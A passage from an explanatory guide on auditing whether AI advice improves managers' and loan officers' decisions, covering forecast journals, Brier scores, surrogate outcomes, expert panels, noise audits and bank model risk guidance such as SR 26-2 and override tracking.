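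The Canadian analysts' Brier score was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016, or 0.074, where the terms measure the variance of the outcomes, discrimination and calibration error. The first term depends only on how often the events happened, so any change in the score between first and final forecasts of the same events must come from the other two. Suppose managers raise 50 forecasts from 60% to 80% after taking advice, and 30 of the events happen. The first forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the final ones are 20 points too high, so the advice made the managers more confident without making them better informed. The executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price showed signs of the same problem.

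### A second look without AI

Even a real improvement between the first and final forecasts may not be due to the advice, because people who return to a question may notice a mistake or remember a relevant fact. In a geopolitical forecasting tournament with 743 participants, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* found that people who deliberated longer and updated their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate. This is only indirect evidence that returning to a question improves a forecast, because careful people may also be better forecasters for other reasons.

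The remedy is to have deciders review a random share of entries a second time without AI. After the first forecast, the software either shows the decider the AI's advice or prompts her to reconsider the same file for about as long. She records a second forecast in both cases. The scores below are invented.

| Average Brier score | First forecast | Second forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
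| Second look with AI advice | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Second look without AI | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute an improvement of 0.04 to the advice, but half of that came from people reconsidering their forecasts. People in the group without AI can see the advice as soon as they have recorded their second forecast, so the company delays it by only a few minutes and nobody has to make the final decision without it.

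Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 1,000 entries in each group if the changes in score had a standard deviation of 0.16 in both. Few companies record that many forecasts. Measuring pull takes far fewer entries, about 35 per group if advice moves forecasts 10 points further than a second look does and the movements have a standard deviation of 15 points. A small company may therefore learn how strongly a tool influences its directors long before it learns whether that influence improves their forecasts.

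### Evidence from intelligence analysts and forecasters

Most of the support for using journals to audit AI advice comes by analogy from people who were not running companies. The closest test is a study by Alshehri and colleagues, described in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students learning to write with AI kept logs of their prompts, the AI's answers, what they accepted or rejected, and why. Their writing became more fluent, but the logs were one part of a larger teaching programme, so the study cannot show what the logs contributed.

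Mandel and Barnes show that an organisation can keep and score such a record for years. They studied 1,514 forecasts made by 15 analysts between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports, and two outside experts later judged what had happened. Of these forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The analysts were underconfident, meaning that events they called likely happened even more often than they had said. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes translated words such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 other forecasts and found the same pattern.

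An organisation that finds a stable bias can correct for it. Mandel and Barnes used a formula that made the forecasts more extreme, turning 75% into about 92%, for example. The typical gap between forecasts and results fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose the strength of the correction using the same forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They also warn against fitting one to a small set of forecasts.

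Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubt that the analysts' scores prove unusual skill. Over half of the forecasts had nearly perfect scores, which suggests that many questions were easy. Experts rated the difficulty afterwards, when hindsight could have affected their ratings. Unequal difficulty is also a problem when a company compares a director who forecasts steady sales with one who forecasts new markets. Comparing each person's first and final forecasts of the same event largely avoids this problem.

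Tetlock and Mellers also point out that the Brier score penalises overestimating and underestimating the chance of an event equally, although missing a war is usually worse than a false alarm. Someone can therefore have a good Brier score and still choose badly. The auditor also needs management's view of how serious each kind of error is.

### Judging people on their reasons or their results

Whoever reviews the journal can hold people accountable for how they decided or for how accurate they were. Outcome bias is one argument for judging the process. In *How to improve project funding decisions*, an eye-tracking study, van Rinsum (2020) found that focusing on process led to better decisions than focusing on outcomes. But in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found this advantage in relatively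 simple tasks and not in more complex ones, which presumably include buying a company.

In a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants, pooled forecasts were most accurate when the organisers judged people on accuracy alone. That group's forecasts scored 0.28 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The forecasts of people judged on their methods and explanations scored 0.33, and those of people judged on both scored 0.30. However, the organisers tested only one way of judging the process, and forecasters receive feedback on far more questions than directors do.

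A company can sensibly score forecasts in batches and have someone who does not know the outcomes read the reasons given for them. Rewarding the best-written reasons would be a mistake, especially now that an AI can write them.

### Whether writing reasons makes people more careful

Tao and colleagues tested the effect of requiring written reasons in an experiment with 129 students on a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from the language model GPT-4.1. The researchers had deliberately put flaws in four of the suggestions, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. All the students accepted or rejected each suggestion, but a random half also had to write a brief reason each time.

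| Suggestions accepted | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound | 81% | 86% |

The drop in accepted flawed suggestions was statistically significant, but the rise in accepted sound ones was not. Requiring students to decide on each suggestion separately did not seem to help on its own. Of those who did this without writing reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of another group who could accept them all at once.

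Many of the reasons were shallow. Some students wrote only "worth adding" or repeated the benefits claimed in the AI's output. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. More often, students rejected it because it did not fit their argument, a reason that would not protect them from a false claim that did fit.

Writing a reason also takes time and may hint that something is wrong, so the effect may not have come from the reasoning itself. The benefit would probably be smaller at work, because half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed. If one in ten were flawed and the effect stayed the same, people would accept 2.4 fewer flawed suggestions for every hundred suggestions they received. Students working on an ungraded exercise may also have made less effort than a director spending the company's money.

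The wording of a journal's questions may matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts that asked people to think while writing with AI. The "Assumptions" group missed the AI's errors least often, and the "WhatIf" group missed them most often. A journal could therefore have people record what the advice assumes as well as why they followed it.

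### How a journal can mislead

Entries written after the outcome are worthless as forecasts, because people who know what happened tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did. Entries written after the advice but before the outcome are harder to detect. For example, a director can consult a chatbot at home and then record its answer as her own first judgement. Locked timestamps do not prevent this, but the auditor can look for first forecasts that are suspiciously close to the tool's output.

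Reconstructing past decisions can still be useful when no journal exists. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, describe a bank manager who scored bad loans on various factors to see which explained the size of the losses. She found weak underwriting, such as lending to clients with poor finances or no history with the bank. But an analysis of bad loans alone cannot show whether the same weaknesses were just as common among repaid loans, whereas a journal covers both kinds of loan.

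People may also write reasons to protect themselves. *Do the Right Thing* describes how managers who must justify their answers can come to favour the style of decision their department approves of, so an analyst cites figures and a designer cites judgement. Forecasters can become defensive too. The Canadian analysts were more underconfident on important questions, which Mandel and Barnes attribute to professional caution. People get the best Brier scores on average by stating what they really believe, but this encourages honesty only if their managers do not punish single confident mistakes.

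Selective logging can distort the results even if every entry is honest. In the METR experiment described earlier, many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. A director might likewise leave out decisions that the tool made for her or that she is ashamed of. The company should set a rule for which decisions need an entry, such as every contract above a certain value, and the auditor should compare the journal with the contracts signed. The auditor can then test how much the missing entries could affect the results. When Mandel and Barnes put back the forecasts with unclear outcomes and gave them middling results, the average score only worsened from 0.074 to 0.090.

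Directors may also leave out their doubts if they expect an opponent in court to see them. In some countries, an opponent can demand internal documents, which could include a director's written doubts about a purchase. The company should take legal advice on access and retention before anyone writes an entry, and should not promise confidentiality that a court could override.

Finally, a manager may ask the AI to explain why she followed its advice, which will produce a fluent entry that contains none of her own thinking. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes measuring how similar people's writing is to the AI's suggestions, and an auditor could compare the reasons in the journal with the logged advice in the same way. High similarity is a reason to talk to the manager, but it doesn't prove that the AI did her thinking, since she may agree with the advice and borrow its words. Low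 similarity is also weak evidence, because a second chatbot can rephrase the first one's answer. Asking the manager to explain a sample of entries aloud is a better check.

### Users' own sense of the benefit

Asking people whether the tool helps them would be much easier, but there is evidence against relying on their answers. The clearest comes from software development, where researchers can time the work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers complete 246 real tasks and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each.

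| Effect of AI on time per task | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers had done the work themselves, on projects they had known for years on average, and still believed AI had saved them time.

The slowdown METR found in its first study is out of date. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025, METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new ones. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, and they were probably too low because developers withheld some tasks from the experiment.

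Self-reports have risen much further. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. People can use AI to quickly finish tasks that were hardly worth doing, and a manager who gets an analysis in ten minutes may feel helped without deciding any better. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value. METR could inspect public work from two of the seven people with the highest estimates, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

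TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the second experiment and estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. The developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. Deciders can therefore record in the journal, before they see the advice, how useful they expect it to be. The auditor can then check whether the advice improves forecasts most where people expected it to.

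METR later gave all participants the same task in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). They had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone used AI, the result shows the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the benefit of either over working without AI. But it was based on the speed of the finished programs, so it did not depend on whether participants felt they had worked faster.

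## When outcomes arrive late or never

Forecasts recorded in advance give an auditor early evidence, but she can score them only once someone knows what happened. For many decisions, nobody will know for years, if ever. Four problems can cause this.

| Problem | Example | What an auditor can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is late | A loan approved today may default in two years | Early measurements that predict default |
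| The decision hides the outcome | A refused applicant never shows whether she would have repaid | Estimates from an expert panel, checked with cases whose answers the auditor knows |
| The records hold only a poor proxy | An employer wants good work but records supervisors' ratings | Several proxies, compared with one another |
| No fact settles the matter | Directors choose between two defensible strategies | Ratings that allow several right answers, noise audits, a review of the process |

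A single decision, such as whom to hire, can have several of these problems. A hire takes a year or more to judge, the organisation never learns how the people it turned down would have performed, and the ratings of those hired may reflect whom the supervisor likes.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Suppose a bank's officers set the terms of approved loans, and a tool advises them on a random half. After six months, 6% of the loans with advice are in arrears, compared with 8% of those without. The bank wants to know how many will default within two years. Among its older loans, 50% of accounts with early arrears later defaulted, as did 4% of the rest.

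| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in early arrears | 8% | 6% |
| Expected defaults among them | 8% × 50% = 4.00% | 6% × 50% = 3.00% |
| Expected defaults among the rest | 92% × 4% = 3.68% | 94% × 4% = 3.76% |
| Predicted default rate | 7.68% | 6.76% |

This calculation is a simple case of the surrogate index, a method that Athey, Chetty and colleagues set out in *The Surrogate Index* (2025). The index is the average long-term outcome among past cases with the same early measurements and background. An auditor can use it to combine several early measurements, such as missed payments and overdraft use, and weight each by how well it predicted default in the past instead of guessing which matters most.

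The method depends on three conditions. The advice must be assigned to loans at random, or the auditor must be able to adjust for whatever determined which loans got it. The advice must affect default only through the early measurements, a condition called surrogacy. Finally, old and new loans that look the same after six months must default at the same rate afterwards, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

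Surrogacy would fail if the tool recommended smaller instalments over a longer period. Fewer borrowers would miss a payment in the first six months, but borrowers would stay in debt for longer. If the default rate among accounts without early arrears rose from 4% to 5% as a result, total defaults would reach 7.70% and the predicted gain would disappear. The bank could not detect this from the early data, because it has default outcomes only for loans made without the advice. The loans made with the advice are still too recent to have defaulted. Athey and colleagues confirm that nobody can test surrogacy with data of this kind.

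Early arrears may also be more a symptom of financial trouble than a cause of it. A borrower with an unsteady income is more likely to miss an early payment and more likely to default later. A reminder may get her to pay on time in the first months without making her income steadier. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such common causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects. In the loan example, if only half of the 46-point gap in default rates is due to the arrears themselves, the advice prevents 0.46 defaults per hundred loans instead of 0.92. An early gain can even accompany a long-term loss, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also identifies common causes as the method's main weakness and proposes a correction.

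The example covers only the terms of approved loans because, if the advice also changed whom officers approved, the two groups would contain different borrowers. The old rates of 50% and 4% might then not apply to the new borrowers.

### How well surrogates have worked

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California job-training trial that followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its first six quarters, using records from three other sites to link early and late employment. The predicted effect on employment was close to the measured effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that from the second month on, index-based estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

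The standard error is smaller because the index leaves out variation in late outcomes that the early measurements do not predict. This makes the estimate more precise if surrogacy holds, but otherwise the bank gets a narrow range centred on the wrong value.

Online platforms have the most experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. But when Facebook stopped using certain measures of content quality for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month and less active after two years.

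The experts also found that complex indices often do little better than an early measurement of the outcome, and that managers distrust an index nobody can explain. A bank could therefore start with early arrears alone. However, most of this experience comes from changes to websites, and two months is short compared with the term of a loan.

A surrogate can also stop predicting the final outcome once people start trying to improve the surrogate itself. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where users' activity after 7 days has predicted their activity after 60. If the platform starts sending a notification every 7 days, it may raise the first figure without raising the second. Similarly, a bank could reduce early arrears by granting payment holidays in the first six months, without making borrowers any better able to repay.

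Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires running at least some experiments to the end. The bank should therefore treat its six-month result as provisional, keep both groups of loans separate in its records, and later compare the predicted defaults with the actual ones. A surrogate that passes this check for advice on loan terms may still fail for a tool that chooses applicants.

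### Records that measure the wrong thing

A proxy can mislead even when it arrives on time and covers everyone. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a tool that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care by predicting what each patient would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. According to the abstract, correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

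An auditor who checked the tool's predictions against actual costs could have found them accurate. She could also have concluded that doctors made better decisions with the tool, if she counted a decision as right whenever the patient's care turned out to be expensive.

*Ground(less) Truth* reviewed 72 experiments on people deciding with AI and found that 66 treated a proxy as the outcome that mattered. It suggests several ways to check a proxy. One is to imagine a tool that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry people. If a hiring tool predicted supervisors' ratings perfectly, an employer might still worry that supervisors underrate quiet people. Another is to see whether a result also appears in other measures of the same thing, such as sales, customer complaints and how long employees stay.

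A third check is to calculate how wrong the proxy would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose supervisors rate 70% of recruits as good when managers hire without advice and 75% when they hire with it. If the true figure is 70% in both groups, the gain would still appear if supervisors rated one in six of the weak recruits hired with advice as good and rated everyone else correctly. That error is plausible if supervisors know which recruits the tool recommended, so the employer should not tell them.

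Activity measures are a tempting proxy for the value of AI because they change quickly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 software developers before and after they adopted AI tools, matching each to a similar developer from a year earlier.

| Measure | Increase with all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to code | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
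| Software releases | 30% |

New apps also became more common in the main app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains mainly to later stages of the work that still depend on people, such as review. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports their view that AI may relieve these bottlenecks as it improves.

The study was not a randomised trial, and its only evidence on quality was how much people used the software. It examined output rather than decisions, but an organisation can also mistake activity for quality when it assesses its managers' decisions. Managers may read twice as many reports or compare twice as many scenarios without making better decisions.

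### Asking experts what would have happened

When a decision prevents an auditor from observing its outcome, the auditor can ask experts to estimate it. A bank might need these estimates if it has no holdout, or if it wants to know how many good applicants it refuses in total. A bank with a holdout does not need experts to find the change in its errors.

The most thorough example comes from intensive care. Many patients are in a coma after a cardiac arrest, and doctors may withdraw life support if recovery looks very unlikely. The patient then dies, so nobody learns whether she would have woken. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients who had died after life support was withdrawn, or from organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts at a time saw each case by video, with the brain scans,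 and could ask questions. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven ranges.

The experts all put the chance below 1% in 36.2% of cases and at 1% or more in 15.9%. In the other 47.9%, they disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

Elmer and colleagues used two checks that any panel could copy. They included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The median estimate of these patients' chance of recovery was above 50%, and the lowest was between 25% and 50%. They also showed experts 34 cases a second time, at least a year later, and the typical expert chose the same range again.

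These checks leave a large gap. All the planted patients had recovered, so they could reveal experts who were too pessimistic but not experts who were too optimistic. The experts also knew that the other patients had died. And they had trained in hospitals where a death after withdrawal seems to confirm that the case was hopeless, so they may all share the same error.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these estimates to evaluate models that predict recovery. Their data covered 2,497 patients, of whom 1,429 had hidden outcomes. The table compares two of the models.

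| | Trained on known outcomes only | Trained to match the experts closely |
|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes: chance of ranking a patient who recovered above one who did not | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Known outcomes: Brier score (lower is better) | 0.116 | 0.407 |
| Hidden outcomes: average distance from the experts' estimate | 41 points | 5 points |

The two models do equally well on the usual ranking test, but they give very different chances of recovery to the patients whose outcomes nobody saw. The model that agreed most with the experts was less accurate on known outcomes. It did much worse than giving every patient with a known outcome the same 68% chance, the share who recovered, which would have scored about 0.218. Shen and colleagues do not treat the experts' estimates as the truth. They recommend reporting results for known and hidden outcomes separately, so that whoever chooses a model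 can see the trade-off.

A bank could ask experienced officers from other branches to read refused applications and estimate each applicant's chance of default. The officers should not see the tool's score, the original decision or one another's estimates. The auditor would mix in approved applications, some for loans that were repaid and some for loans that defaulted, after removing anything that shows they were approved.

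With only a few planted files, the auditor can detect only a large error in the panel's estimates. If the panel expects 30% of the applicants in these files to default and the true rate is 20%, she needs about 150 files for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 files, she could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more. A panel that passes this test may still be less accurate on refused applicants, who differ from approved ones in ways that led an officer to refuse them. The auditor should therefore repeat her calculation with the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates for each case, and check whether her conclusion about the advice changes.

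### When the reference answers come from the same source as the tool

A panel can also test accepted answers. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI tool. The tool had been trained on labels from a public database, and the researchers first scored the students against labels from that database. They then asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade the images without seeing the labels, the tool's answers or the students' answers. The panel judged 23 of the 50 images too unclear to classify.

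| Students' accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Against the database, 50 images | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Against the panel, 27 clear images | 78.4% | 80.8% |

The gain was statistically significant when measured against the database (p = 0.002) but not against the panel (p = 0.178). The gain also halved against the panel, and it had come mostly from the unclear images. The loss of significance alone would mean little, because a test with 27 images has less statistical power than one with 50.

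A tool repeats any consistent mistakes in the labels it learned from. If students using the tool are graded against those same labels, they gain a mark for copying such a mistake and lose one for spotting it. The same could happen in a company that trains a hiring tool on its managers' past ratings and then uses those managers' ratings to judge whether the tool helps.

The panel was not a reliable authority either. Before its members discussed their differences, their agreement on whether an image showed arthritis was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Baltay and colleagues therefore call the panel a competing standard rather than a proven improvement. An auditor with two competing standards should report the result under both.

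### Questions with more than one right answer

Experts may disagree because one of them is mistaken, or because the case has several reasonable answers. An auditor cannot tell which if the review form makes each expert pick one answer. Suppose ten experts review a company's plan to buy a supplier. Eight think that either buying the supplier or signing a long contract with it would be defensible, and two would accept only the contract. Forced to choose, seven pick the contract and three pick the purchase. If the auditor treats the majority answer as correct, a tool that recommended buying will be marked wrong, although eight of the ten experts consider its advice reasonable.

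People and models who hold the same view of an ambiguous case may still choose different answers if they can give only one. The remedy is to let experts mark every answer they would accept, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a response set in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They studied language models that grade the output of other AI systems. Organisations usually check such models by comparing their grades with single answers from people. When five commercial models rated whether online comments were toxic, the model that did best on this check performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several right answers.

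The finding matters to a company that wants a language model to grade its managers' decisions. It also leads to a better form for human panels, one that records response sets. The auditor can then count how often people, with and without the advice, choose an option that most experts reject.

The auditor has to decide beforehand how many experts must accept an option, because almost any option would pass if the number were too low. Guerdan and colleagues also account for the fact that an expert may overlook an option she would accept on reflection. If the experts accept every option in most cases, their judgments reveal little about whether the advice helped.

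### Noise audits

An auditor without reference answers can still give several people the same case and measure how far their answers differ. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a noise audit in their book *Noise* (2021). In one such audit, executives at an insurance company wrote realistic cases, and underwriters each set a premium without consulting anyone. The researchers took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. If one underwriter asks for $7,250 and another for $12,750, the difference is $5,500, or 55% of the average.

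That was the median difference between the company's underwriters. The median difference between its claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, was 43%. Executives had typically expected around 10%. Customers were therefore paying very different premiums depending on who handled their file, and nobody had noticed because only one underwriter normally sees each case.

The audit can also show where the variation comes from. Some people are stricter than others on every case, some are strict on different cases, and some give a different answer when they see the same case again. A bank that repeats the audit with AI advice can see which of these differences the advice reduces. If it mainly brings strict and lenient officers closer together, an applicant's result depends less on which officer handles the application.

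Less noise does not always mean less error, because everyone may move towards the same wrong answer. For numerical estimates, the relation is exact:

**Mean squared error = bias² + variance**

Bias is the average error, and variance is the square of the standard deviation (the spread of errors around that average). Suppose adjusters estimate claim costs in thousands of dollars.

| | Bias | Spread | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
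|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 2 | 10 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| With advice | 9 | 6 | 81 | 36 | 117 |

The estimates have become worse, even though a noise audit would show the spread falling by 40%, which looks like a success. With a spread of 6, the advice reduces the error only if the bias stays below about 8.2.

The noise audit cannot detect the bias because it compares people's estimates with one another, not with the right answer. The auditor can detect it by including old claims whose final cost the company knows. Squared error, like the Brier score, treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally harmful.

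### Scoring the process

For some decisions, even a panel that accepts several answers will not settle whether the choice was good. A reviewer can still judge how the directors made the choice by asking whether they considered a real alternative, looked for evidence against the option they preferred, checked the tool's main claims against another source, and listened to anyone who disagreed.

Scoring only the process makes most sense when outcomes are rare and depend heavily on luck. A process score is available immediately, covers refusals as well as approvals, and does not count the effects of a recession against a director. Poor proxies are another reason to score only the process, though *Ground(less) Truth* recommends measuring both process and outcomes. Its examples of process include how people weigh factors in a decision and whether they treat those affected fairly.

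To reduce bias in the scoring, the auditor should write the questions in advance and have two reviewers answer them separately. The reviewers should not know how the decision turned out or, if the auditor can remove this from the documents, whether the directors used AI. If the reviewers often disagree, the scores are too unreliable to use.

The main objection to grading decisions by their process is that an orderly process can produce a wrong decision. Directors who compare five options, invite a critic and list their assumptions would get full marks even if every figure they used rested on a sales forecast that was 30% too high. Conversely, an experienced officer who senses that an applicant is lying may decide correctly but get a poor mark because she cannot explain her suspicion.

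AI advice makes this objection stronger. A process score is a surrogate for good decisions, so it depends on the same assumption as early arrears. Suppose 60% of a company's well-documented purchases have succeeded, and 40% of its poorly documented ones. If AI raises the share of well-documented purchases from 50% to 90%, the success rate should rise from 50% to 58%, provided the old relation still holds. But careful documents used to be a sign that someone had thought carefully. If the AI now writes the alternatives and counterarguments, and the directors think no harder than before, the success rate may stay at 50%.

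Careful people can also follow a faulty process for years if nothing corrects them. Elmer and colleagues point out that when doctors withdraw treatment from patients they consider hopeless, those patients die, which reinforces the doctors' belief that the prognosis was right. A reviewer who checked only whether the doctors had followed the protocol would find nothing wrong.

The auditor can test a process score in two ways. Where the company makes many smaller decisions with known results, such as renewing supply contracts, she can check whether high-scoring decisions turned out better, including those made since it adopted the AI. For rare decisions, she can run an exercise in which the directors review an invented purchase using an AI briefing that contains a serious false figure. If they approve the purchase without finding the error and their file still scores highly, the score is measuring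 how well they document decisions, not how well they examine them.

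## Model risk management in banks

Model risk management is the practice of listing, validating, monitoring and challenging the quantitative models a bank uses. An auditor who wants to know whether a credit score improves lending decisions will usually start with the bank's model risk team, which already has the score, its data and years of test results. Those results describe the score in detail but include much less information about the officers who read it.

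### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance that shaped model risk management in banks. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks with many complex models. They define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit score fits this definition, but simple spreadsheet arithmetic does not.

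The new guidance, SR 26-2, is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. SR 11-7 called for banks to review every model at least once a year, whereas under SR 26-2 the timing can vary with the model.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk. SR 11-7 defined it as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. SR 26-2 limits those consequences to financial ones, so wrongly refusing someone a loan counts as model risk only to the extent that the bank loses money.

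SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore has to choose its own controls for a chatbot that reads a loan file and recommends refusal, although the guidance does cover a tool that reads the same file and shows the officer a 12% chance of default.

In April, the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these excluded systems, "in the near future". In May, the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

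### Listing and rating a credit model

Suppose a bank builds a score that estimates the chance of default on personal loans. The bank does not consider applicants who score below 620, and it automatically approves those who score above 659. Officers see the score for applicants from 620 to 659.

The model risk team first adds the score to the inventory of all the bank's models. A useful entry lists the score's purpose, owner, version, data and known limitations. Someone auditing decisions would also want it to list the officers who see the score and what they are allowed to do with it.

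The team then rates how much the model matters. Under SR 26-2, materiality depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how significant its output is to business decisions. Banks can measure exposure by portfolio size, but this is a poor guide to how much an advisory tool influences decisions. For example, two scores may each cover $2 billion of loans even if officers almost always follow one and ignore the other.

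Before the bank uses the score, validators review its conceptual soundness. They examine why the developers chose this design and these data, what they assumed, and whether their tests support those choices. In lending, validators also examine how the developers filled in the missing repayment records of refused applicants. If the bank needs the model urgently, it can start using it before validation is complete, but it should tell users about its limitations and consider restricting its use.

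### Comparing predictions with repayments

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened, for example by back-testing. The table shows an invented back-test on 10,000 approved loans.

| Score band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620–659 | 2,000 | 160 (8%) | 210 (10.5%) |
| 660–699 | 3,000 | 120 (4%) | 126 (4.2%) |
| 700 and above | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 48 (1%) |

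The score ranks borrowers in the right order, but the lowest band had 50 more defaults than it predicted. If loans default independently, the standard deviation in that band is about 12 defaults, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. A validator would normally recommend recalibrating the score to predict more defaults there.

But officers chose which applicants in that band got a loan. Suppose they approved half of 4,000 applicants. The back-test is consistent with two very different situations.

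| Lowest band | Score is right: 8% of applicants would default | Score is too low: 13% would default |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 applicants | 320 defaults | 520 defaults |
| The 2,000 approved | 210 | 210 |
| The 2,000 refused | 110 (5.5%) | 310 (15.5%) |

The validator cannot tell from the repayment records alone whether the score is right or too low, because the bank observes repayment only for applicants it approved (the selective labels problem). If the score is right, the officers approved the worse half of the applicants, and recalibrating the score would hide their mistakes. If it is too low, the officers approved the better half and saved the bank from many more defaults.

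### Challenger models

Validators can also compare the score with a challenger, an alternative model built for the same purpose. Suppose each model flags the 2,000 loans it rates riskiest out of the 10,000. The existing score flags 210 of the 384 defaults (55%), and the challenger flags 240 (63%). Refusing the loans flagged by the challenger instead would have avoided 30 more defaults and kept 30 more good borrowers.

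This comparison tends to favour the challenger. The bank used the existing score to refuse the applicants that score rated worst, so the data leave out the people on whom it may have been most accurate. The challenger would also approve some of the people the bank refused, and it is unknown whether they would have repaid.

Some lenders test a challenger model live by using it to score a random share of new applications, while the current model scores the rest. If officers see these scores, the bank learns which model leads to better decisions, but not whether either is better than no score. Adding a third random group to the same test, with officers seeing only the application file, would answer that question.

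### Override tracking

Override tracking is the step in model risk management that comes closest to examining decisions. In credit scoring, a bank typically counts low-side overrides (approvals of applicants who score below the cut-off) and high-side overrides (refusals of applicants who score above it), records a reason for each, and compares the rates between branches and officers. It then tracks how many low-side overrides default. Many lenders also cap the number of low-side overrides, since frequent exceptions defeat the purpose of a cut-off.

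Overrides can also reveal discrimination, as in the earlier hiring example, where managers made exceptions for men far more often than for women.

SR 11-7 said banks should analyse the reasons for overrides and how the overridden cases performed. It treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as signs that the model might need rebuilding. SR 26-2, which replaced it, does not mention overrides. When the OCC adopted the new guidance, it also rescinded Bulletin 1997-24, its examination guidance on credit scoring models, which had dealt with overrides in more detail.

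Even a carefully kept override log does not measure how advice affects decisions. The table shows what the log records when an officer's first view differs from the tool's recommendation.

| Her first view | Tool recommends | Her decision | In the override log? | Advice changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Decline | Approve | Yes | No |
| Approve | Decline | Decline | No | Yes |
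| Decline | Approve | Decline | Yes | No |
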